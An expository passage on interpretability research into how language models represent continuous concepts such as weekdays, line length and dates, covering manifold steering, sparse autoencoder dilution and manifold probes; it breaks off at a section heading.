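Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They saved the activation at the last token of each question, just before the answer, at layer 28 of 32. Then they built the curve:

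1. They reduced the activations to their 64 main principal components.
2. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven centroids.
3. They fitted a cubic spline through the centroids in a closed loop. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves, one for each gap between neighbouring points, that join without kinks.

They did the same with the model's answers. Each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The Hellinger distance between two such lists *p* and *q* is

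distance = √(½ × sum of (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²)

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. If one answer gives Monday a probability of 1 and another splits the probability evenly between Monday and Tuesday, the distance is 0.54. The seven average answers also lie in order around a loop. When the right answer is Friday, for example, Thursday and Saturday get most of the remaining probability.

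Wurgaft and colleagues then checked whether values that are far apart on one curve are also far apart on the other. They repeated the check for months of the year, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The table shows how closely distances along the output curve correlate with two kinds of distance between activations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
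|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The weekday result is the least informative of the four. On a perfectly even circle of radius 1, the straight-line distances between days one, two and three steps apart are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, and the distances around the circle are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69. The two sets correlate at 0.99, so a high correlation is easy to get with seven points on a loop.

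Seven centroids also give only 21 distances, so Wurgaft and colleagues added points from between the days on both fitted curves, though no question had produced those points. The ages, which run from 10 to 100, gave enough centroids without added points, and for them the curve did far better than the straight line.

### Around the circle or straight across

Manifold steering means moving the activation along the fitted curve. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along the curve between the two centroids. They put each point into the model at the last token of 16 questions and averaged the resulting probabilities. For comparison, they did the same with 50 points on the straight line between the centroids.

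As the activation moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* includes an interactive demonstration where readers can drag an activation along both routes and see the probabilities change.

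To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each one with the nearest point on the output curve, using

deviation = −log(sum of √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ))

and added up the deviations at all 50 points.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve gives the smaller total deviation every time, by a factor of 2.8 on average. For weekdays, though, both totals are small. The deviation between the certain answer and the evenly split one above is 0.35, about the same as the total for steering along the curve over the whole route.

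The comparison also slightly favours the curve. Straight-line steering replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the activation from the original question, which may have helped keep the answers normal.

The output curve is itself a spline through seven averages, which is a bigger problem for our question. An answer split between Monday and Tuesday counts as natural because the fitted curve passes close to it, whether or not the model ever gives such an answer without steering.

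Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and, for weekdays, did not reward curved paths. The path it found still bent towards the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Results were similar for months and letters, but weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

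This is better evidence that the curved arrangement matters for the output, because the search didn't use the activation curve. But the target outputs between the days still came from a spline, and all the interventions took place at layer 28, shortly before the model's answer.

### Seven steps

*Spokes, not a Ring* directly tested the stretches between the days. The researchers fitted the same kind of spline in Llama-3.1-8B, but steered at layer 2, at the token that names the day. They also used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", because a question that demands a weekday might force the model to pick one of seven answers and so make any representation look discrete. The seven days had 74 per cent of the next-token probability in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but 2 per cent after the ordinary sentences.

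To move a sentence's activation around the circle, the researchers computed

new activation = old activation + point on the curve − centroid of the sentence's own day

They went around the circle in equal steps and measured how much the output changed. It hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so a graph of the total change looks like a staircase with seven steps. The change was much smoother when they steered at layer 28 instead.

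They then measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The Jacobian is a table that lists the effect of each number in the early activation on each number in the later one. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives a single score for all directions. For a Jacobian with rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), the score is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

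Sensitivity is worth measuring because earlier studies found that models are fairly insensitive to small changes around activations that occur in normal use, and more sensitive around other activations. If the points between the days were ordinary activations, sensitivity should be about as low there as at the days. Instead, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity continued outwards beyond the circle, like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times higher sensitivity was between the days than at them.

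| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the circle | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers in the first row mostly reflect the staircase, since they measure how fast the model switches from treating the day as Monday to treating it as Tuesday. The random directions are a better test of whether the region is unusual, because they are unrelated to the day. For those directions, the difference is only 9 per cent in Llama, and there is none in GPT-2 XL.

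The weekday tokens could also have caused the pattern, because steering around the circle strongly changes their logits. When the researchers removed these tokens from the output, the changes became smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

### Very early on Monday

Low sensitivity at the days is indirect evidence about whether the circle is continuous. A more direct approach is to look for texts whose activations lie between the days, and texts that mention a time of day are the obvious candidates.

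Engels and colleagues found that the days and months in SAE features sat in separate clusters, with nothing in between. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next one, as if position on the circle tracked time continuously through the week. The morning and evening of each day followed the same pattern. But the plots couldn't show whether the model uses these positions.

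*Spokes, not a Ring* repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Activations shifted in the directions that Engels and colleagues had described, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and on a true seven-day clock, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

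The model did represent the time of day, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to that plane.

An intervention made the difference clear. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the average hour it predicted. They then changed the activation at the name of the day in one of three ways, always by the same distance:

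| Change to the activation | Effect on the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the circle, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Along the difference between "late" and "early", outside the circle | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |
| In a random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |

Moving halfway to Thursday therefore changed the predicted time by about a minute. Engels and colleagues' observation holds up, but Llama very probably does not read the time of day from the circle. The observation was originally made in Mistral, so repeating the intervention there would be useful.

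### Monday or Wednesday

The space between the days could also represent uncertainty. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day and recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

When a sentence favoured neither day, the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. If uncertainty lay along the circle, they should have been halfway around the arc between the two days. For days two steps apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius as the sentence went from certain to evenly split, while the average angle from the nearest day hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day instead.

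Averages can hide this. Suppose half the activations are at Monday and half at Wednesday. On our even circle, their average is (0.39, 0.49), which points exactly towards Tuesday, even though none of the sentences mentioned Tuesday. The researchers avoided this mistake by analysing the two groups separately.

The same pattern appeared with five other kinds of wording, including percentages and odds. But the two groups were too close to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, so the evidence is best for days two or three steps apart.

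Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty had its own dimension. They asked Llama-3.1-70B about intervals of up to 20 days, and the model became less certain as the interval grew. When they sorted the questions by interval, each group formed a separate circle, and the circles together formed a shape like a curved cylinder.

### Weekdays in web text

Points between the days could still represent something nobody has thought to test. To look for it, *Spokes, not a Ring* collected about 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. It used a third of them to find the plane of the circle and plotted the rest.

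Activations for the same day were scattered widely, typically 0.65 radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so many activations in the plot lay in the gaps between days. At first sight, this seems to support a continuous circle.

The scatter might arise because the preceding words move Monday around the circle towards Tuesday, or because they shift all seven days by the same amount. To find out which, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one.

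Suppose a business report shifts every activation on our even circle by (−0.4, 0.4). Monday moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), which looks like a point between Monday and Tuesday. But the average of all seven days also moves, from (0, 0) to (−0.4, 0.4), and subtracting it returns Monday to (1, 0). If the report had instead rotated the circle around its center, the average would have stayed at (0, 0), and subtracting it would have left Monday out of place.

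After the subtraction, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, leaving seven separate clusters. The preceding words mostly shift all the days together, so the same point on the plot can represent Monday in one text and something closer to Tuesday in another.

Sixteen tokens is a short context, and a longer text could conceivably do more to place an event between two days. But this search was the broadest of the three, and it found no sign that ordinary text fills the gaps between days.

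### Why steering late looks smooth

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues steered near the end of the calculation, where the remaining layers turn the activation into probabilities fairly directly, and that step produces smooth changes by itself.

Suppose the logit for each day is 10 times the dot product of the activation with that day's point on our even circle. Moving from Monday towards Tuesday then gives the following probabilities:

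| Position on the circle | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 96% | 2% |
| A quarter of the way to Tuesday | 87% | 13% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% |

These numbers would be the same even if no text ever produced an activation between those for Monday and Tuesday, so a smooth change in the output is weak evidence that the points in between represent anything.

A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can strengthen some differences and suppress others. These later layers seem to treat everything near Monday as Monday. The staircase became more pronounced with more layers between the change and the measurement, which fits this explanation.

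The two studies also steered different circles, one for the day in the question and one for the answer. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested both on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering the named day at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering the answer at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Steering the named day produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the last token never produced the intended answer until layer 18, but did so 83 per cent of the time by layer 31.

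So manifold steering can be the better method even if the circle is seven separate states, because its route passes through the days in order. But this doesn't show what the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents. At the last token, that point might represent an undecided answer. The test of uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because it was done at a full stop, where the model didn't have to name a day.

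The case for seven states also has limits, most of which the researchers point out. Nobody fully understands why models are less sensitive around ordinary activations, so low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that an activation is ordinary. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to the spline, since another curve through the same seven centroids would pass through different points between them. And weekdays have seven separate names, so they are the kind of concept most likely to form separate states. The researchers suggest testing colour next.

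### A quantity without gaps

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that is continuous by nature. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers, such as 533, 460, 689, drawn at random from a normal distribution, or bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activation at each comma must therefore contain an estimate of the distribution's mean and standard deviation. The researchers call this estimate a belief, in the statistical sense.

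They kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The activations formed a smooth, bent curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve. A researcher can check what lies between 300 and 350 by writing a list with a mean of 325 and looking at the activations, whereas with weekdays they first have to guess what an intermediate value might be.

Sarfati and colleagues also compared the two ways of steering, using activations from the last layer. When they moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the output reached a mean of 500, but its spread was much too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

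An even mixture of the two original distributions would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Most of its numbers would fall around 300 and 700, with few around 500, so checking only the mean would miss the difference.

Linear probes could tell the nine means apart at every layer, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction distinguishes the means well along the whole curve.

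The estimate can also change in ways this curve doesn't describe. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the later ones a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. As with the weekdays, the activations left the curve when the model became uncertain, instead of passing through a confident estimate of 500.

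Sarfati and colleagues tested only lists of numbers, and note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language. The position of the simulated car in Goodfire's essay is also continuous, because it can take any value in the valley. Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the curve for the car's position correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. The curve bends back so far that the two ends of the track have similar activations.

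### Giving a meaning to the points in between

Taken together, these experiments suggest five checks for anyone who wants to say what a point between two known values represents:

1. Leave some values out when fitting the curve, and check that real activations for them lie where the curve predicts. For the mean of a list of numbers, this only requires writing more lists.
2. Look at individual activations as well as averages, and first subtract whatever the context does to all the values alike. Otherwise two separate groups, or a shift of the whole circle, can look like a value in between.
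3. Compare the movement with that caused by unrelated changes. A shift of 6 degrees for the time of day means little if "very rainy" has the same effect.
4. Move an activation to the point in an early layer, and check that the output changes in the way that fits the proposed meaning. A change of the same size in other directions should have less effect.
5. Measure sensitivity around the point. Low sensitivity supports the claim that the model normally produces such activations, but it isn't enough without the other checks.

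In Llama-3.1-8B, time of day fails the third and fourth checks on the weekday circle. The curve for the mean of a list does better on the first check, because Sarfati and colleagues obtained real activations at closely spaced values. But they steered at the last layer, where smooth changes are easy to get, so the curve still needs the test in an early layer.

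## Position in a line of text: how sparse autoencoders cover a curve

Researchers can also set the number of characters in a line of text to any value. Language models need to track this number because emails, court rulings and scanned articles often have a maximum line length, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared online in October 2025, explains in unusual detail how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It also shows how a sparse autoencoder represents a curve.

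### Does "aluminum" fit?

Suppose the lines of a text have at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the line would reach 46 characters and the word would fit.

People can see how much room is left on a line, but a model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. The model must also infer the maximum line length from the earlier lines.

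Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude on varied prose after replacing the original line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve in six dimensions

When the researchers averaged Claude's layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to cover 95 per cent of the variation. A linear probe can still do well on such a curve because it needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily. After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, but this score doesn't show that Claude stores the count along a single direction.

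If all 150 counts lay along a single direction, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for the highest counts were enormous. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise in which only nearby counts have very similar vectors.

Fitting many values into few dimensions causes ringing, in which the similarity between two counts falls below zero and then rises again as the gap between them grows. A closed loop built from two waves, like those that shape the weekday circle, shows why. If the similarity of two points at an angle θ is cos θ + cos 2θ, it is 2 for identical points, −1 for points a quarter of the way around and 0 for opposite points. Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulation without text, in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their nearest neighbours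 and repelled the rest.

### Ten features for 150 counts

The researchers trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found the curve through its dictionary of 10 million features. On the word "called" in the example, one active feature responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The researchers averaged each feature's strength at every count and found ten such features. Each rises and falls smoothly over its own range, and the ranges get wider as the count increases.

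Usually two or three of the ten features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Reconstructions from these ten features alone closely followed the curve through all 150 centroids, with slight kinks near the features' vectors. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

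Attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count. Each head in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough measure of how many tokens the line has. The head converts this measure to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

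### Comparing the count with the width

Claude represents the width of each line at the line break that ends it. Attention heads then compare this width with the current count. A head sets the weight it gives an earlier token by multiplying the current token's activation by one matrix and the earlier token's by another, then taking the dot product of the results. In what the researchers call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the curves for count and width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

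As a simplified example, put a count of *i* at an angle of 2*i* degrees on a circle and a width of *k* at 2*k* degrees. If the head turns the count by a further 16 degrees, the dot product is

cos(2*k* − 2*i* − 16)

The dot product is largest when *k* − *i* = 8, so the head attends most to the line break when eight characters remain, whatever the width. With only one dimension, the dot product would be proportional to count × width, so it would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end. The curve therefore makes it possible to compare the count with the width, and it also keeps the counts distinct.

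The measurements fit this account. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between probe vectors for counts and widths (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) is at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's matrices transform the vectors, the similarity is almost 1 for counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

A single boundary head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Claude uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed output differs between these cases.

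In the model's late layers, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. One such boundary, derived from averages, predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by removing its main dimensions from an early layer. This greatly worsened Claude's predictions when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They used the removal of random dimensions as a comparison.

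They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example by replacing the centroid for the true count with the centroid for a different count, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Claude predicted a line break. Because these layers come early, later layers still had to process the altered count, unlike in the steering experiments near the output.

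The most convincing test changed the input text rather than the activations. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of changes to computer code they also attend to the string "@@". The researchers predicted that this string would disturb the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, Claude stopped predicting the line break.

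Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it a lot mostly came from code or served as separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. A vague claim that Claude "represents line length" wouldn't have predicted which strings matter.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Claude combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated parts of their study on models anyone can download. It also found features that rise and fall with position, and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

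### Two ways to cover a circle

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains why an SAE might use ten features for a curve that has only six dimensions. The paper distinguishes two ways for an SAE to represent a curve.

In the first case, called capture, one small group of features reconstructs every point on the curve. A circle of radius 1 needs only two features, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so we also need to add a constant vector of (−1, −1). Strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ then reconstruct the point at angle θ exactly. Both features are active almost everywhere on the circle.

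In the second, called tiling, each feature covers a stretch of the curve. Suppose six features with vectors of length 1 point to evenly spaced positions on the circle, and the SAE may use only one at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest feature, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves an error of length sin φ. The worst points are 30 degrees from the nearest feature, so their squared error is sin² 30° = 0.25.

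| Features on the circle | Greatest angle to the nearest one | Greatest squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.017 | 0.006 |

Doubling the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter. Using two neighbouring features at once would remove the error, even with six features. But as with the weekday circle, sparsity favours having many features and using few at a time.

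Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if the dictionary meets two conditions. It must contain a group of features that exactly spans the curve's *k* dimensions, and no two features in the whole dictionary may have a dot product of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. Neighbours among six evenly spaced features have a dot product of 0.5, so a dictionary that tiles the circle this way breaks the second condition. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a search for the best code, and it does not show that training will find a dictionary that meets the conditions.

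### Dilution

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The total variation explained kept rising well after the number of features matched the curve's dimensions. It would have levelled off at that number if the SAE had captured the curve.

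This pattern is called dilution. Several features together represent each point, as in capture, but the set of active features changes along the curve, as in tiling. Many of the features overlap, so the SAE uses far more than it needs to represent the curve. Claude's ten features for character counts are fairly tidy by comparison.

Most of the SAEs had some features that responded to calendar years with the same last digit and others that indicated the decade. This fits the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, which has a circle with a period of ten.

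How well an SAE captures a shape also depends on how many features it may use at a time. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, with four shapes present in each example. A TopK SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features at a time. When it could use fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and when it could use many more, the features became redundant. But four of these shapes together usually take up more than four dimensions, so even the best setting can't have reproduced them fully.

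An SAE's design affects how it divides up a curve. In the plane of the weekday circle, the TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, while SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty tended to separate them with straight lines. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design assumes a certain arrangement of concepts, and that this assumption affects which concepts the SAE can detect.

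### Looking at one feature at a time

Dilution makes it hard to recognise a curve by reading the texts that activate a single feature. The texts that activate Claude's "35 to 55 characters" feature could come from emails, court rulings or novels, and their words have nothing in common. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features related to line breaks, but couldn't tell how the features differed until they measured them on text with known counts. T-Tech likewise found that automatic descriptions often missed the features' role in counting.

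Even an accurate description of one feature can mislead. Someone who finds a feature for years ending in 7 might conclude that the model has a concept of "ending in 7" and miss the curve of years that the feature helps to represent. Switching the feature off might have little effect because other features cover the same years, and this could look like evidence that the model doesn't use the year.

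Steering has a similar problem. Suppose an activation is at (1, 0) on our circle and we want to move it to the next of the six features, at 60 degrees. Adding that feature's vector gives (1.5, 0.87), which is at only 30 degrees and well outside the circle. To reach the target, we would also have to remove the old feature. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single features often works poorly. Their explanation is plausible for years or temperatures, but many concepts in steering benchmarks don't obviously lie on a curve. They also don't compare steering with one feature against steering with a group.

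They also offer an explanation for why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Turning all six features on the circle by 30 degrees gives a new set that covers it equally well but shares no feature with the old one. When they compared different SAEs, the features' vectors matched poorly, but the SAEs arranged the activations from a given curve in very similar ways.

This may seem to conflict with Peng and colleagues' evidence that many features recur from one SAE to another. But their proof that a model has one fixed set of basic features doesn't apply to features that tile a curve. It assumes that every combination of features can occur, and no line can have both 20 and 120 characters at the same point. Both accounts could be right if the features that recur mostly represent separate concepts and the ones that don't mostly cover curves, though neither study tests this.

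### Searching for groups of features

One remedy is to keep the SAE and look for groups of related features. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping features with similar decoder vectors. This works well for a tiled curve but can miss a captured one, because its few features may be at right angles to one another.

Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together. They record each feature on each token as *s* = +1 if it is active and −1 if not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

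probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all pairs + sum of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly features *i* and *j* are tied to each other once the model has accounted for all the others. With only two features, we can compute it directly:

*J* = ¼ × ln((both active × neither active) / (only first active × only second active))

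Suppose that out of 1,000 tokens, both features are active on 5, each is active alone on 95, and neither is active on 805. Then *J* is ¼ × ln(4,025/9,025), or about −0.20. It is negative because the features are active together on fewer tokens than the 10 expected by chance.

Couplings should be positive between features that capture a curve together, negative between features that each cover a separate stretch of it, and mixed under dilution. The search therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activity varies mainly in a few dimensions.

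In a test on colours, weekdays and temperatures, these couplings separated the concepts clearly, while similarity between decoder vectors did not. But the test used only three features per concept, and a simpler measure (how often one feature is active when another is) did about as well.

The full search, applied to an SAE with 32,768 features, found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement in a scientific text is. This group is a promising lead, but Bhalla and colleagues report no intervention that shows whether Llama uses it.

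Rare features will probably cause trouble for the method. If two features are each active on one token in 1,000, both would be active by chance on only one token in a million, so it takes a lot of text to notice that they never occur together. Bhalla and colleagues call such searches a workaround, because dilution blurs the patterns the searches depend on.

### Features that come in blocks

Another remedy is to use a block-sparse dictionary, in which each entry is a small group of vectors that the encoder switches on or off together. The sparsity rule counts active blocks instead of active vectors, and the strengths within an active block can take whatever values fit best. If negative strengths are allowed, one block with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces our whole circle exactly, whereas twelve separate features used one at a time leave a squared error of up to 0.067.

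Goodfire has developed dictionaries of this kind and reports that they capture curves and surfaces for visual concepts. They may not work as well for language models, where researchers know less about which curves to expect. Researchers also have to choose the block size. The curve for character counts wouldn't fit into a block of two vectors, while a block of twenty could hold several unrelated concepts. Rotating the vectors within a block doesn't change what the block can reconstruct, so researchers have to interpret the block as a whole.

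### Learning the curve from labels

A researcher who already knows the concept can do without a dictionary. Alexander Modell's Manifold Probe, from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extends the linear probe for this purpose. An ordinary probe for years predicts the year itself. Modell's method also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict from the activations. It chooses a function *f*, weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

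sum of (*f*(year) − *w* · activation − *b*)² + λ₁‖*w*‖² + λ₂ × (roughness of *f*)

The last term keeps *f* from changing sharply between neighbouring years. Without further limits, the best *f* would be zero everywhere, so the method requires the values of *f* to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. It then searches for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

For each function, the method also finds the vector *u* that describes how activations change as the function rises. The curve is then

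point for a year = *u*₁ × *f*₁(year) + *u*₂ × *f*₂(year) + …

For weekdays spaced evenly around a circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine, and this sum would trace the circle. The method uses one vector, *w*, to read a function and another, *u*, to store it, as Garg and colleagues' distinction requires.

Modell tested the probe on Llama-2-7B with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the US. For the release dates, the function that was easiest to read was almost the year itself, which an ordinary probe had already found, but other functions were readable too. After Modell rotated the first five functions to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.44 on held-out works. For places, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

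The steering results reported earlier for Llama-2's years came from moving activations along this curve. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14 and was gone by layer 20. Modell compared it only with the unsteered model, so the experiment doesn't show that moving along the curve works better than moving along a straight line.

The mathematics behind the method assumes that the concept is unrelated to everything else in the text, which is not true of real data. For example, if musical styles change over the decades, the "year" curve may partly represent style. The probe may also need tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models. This is a serious difficulty for most concepts, but a short program can label as much text as needed for the length of a line.

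## Calendar dates and durations: how the question changes the shape

The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* learns the shape of a curve from labelled activations. Researchers can also start with a guess, such as a circle, and measure how well the activations fit it. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) does this for dates, clock times, durations and historical events. The team also put different questions after the same dates to see whether the arrangement of the dates in the model would change.

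### From a shape to a score

Principal component analysis alone can't distinguish between shapes, because it finds the largest variation in the activations, whatever causes it. If swapping "took a bus" for "donated clothes" changes the activations more than swapping January for June, the main components will show the actions instead of the dates. When the dates do appear, the plot doesn't measure how circular they are. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of the shape. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* replotted the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and both bent through the third.

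Tiblias and colleagues call their method supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS). Each date gets a label between 0 (1 January) and 1 (31 December), and the method then has four steps:

1. Choose a shape and compute the distance it implies between every two labels.
2. Find points that have these distances, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between towns.
3. Use ridge regression to fit a linear projection *W* from the activations to these points.
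4. Apply *W* to held-out activations and compare the distances between them with the distances the shape implies.

If two labels differ by δ, their distance is

- δ on a line
- 2 sin(πδ/2) on a semicircle
- 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle
- 1 for separate clusters, or 0 if the labels are the same.

For 15 January and 15 December, δ is 334/364, so the dates are about 0.918 of a year apart on a line. On a circle, the shorter way round is about 0.082 of a full turn. With a radius of 1, the distance between them is 2 sin(0.082π), or about 0.51.

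| Dates | Line | Semicircle | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January and 15 June | 0.41 | 1.21 | 1.93 |
| 15 January and 15 December | 0.92 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

Only the circle puts December closer to January than June is.

Ideally, *W* would minimise

loss = sum over all pairs of (‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖² − *d*ᵢⱼ²)²

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are two activations and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance the shape implies. Minimising this directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues use steps 2 and 3 as a shortcut. SMDS is therefore a linear probe whose targets are points on the chosen shape.

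The error on held-out activations is the stress:

*S* = sum of (‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / sum of *d*ᵢⱼ²

Suppose the projection puts 15 January and 15 December 0.61 apart, when the circle implies 0.51. This pair adds 0.01 to the numerator and 0.26 to the denominator, so the stress for this pair alone is 0.038. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so that higher scores are better, and this pair would score about 3.3.

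### Circles, lines and clusters

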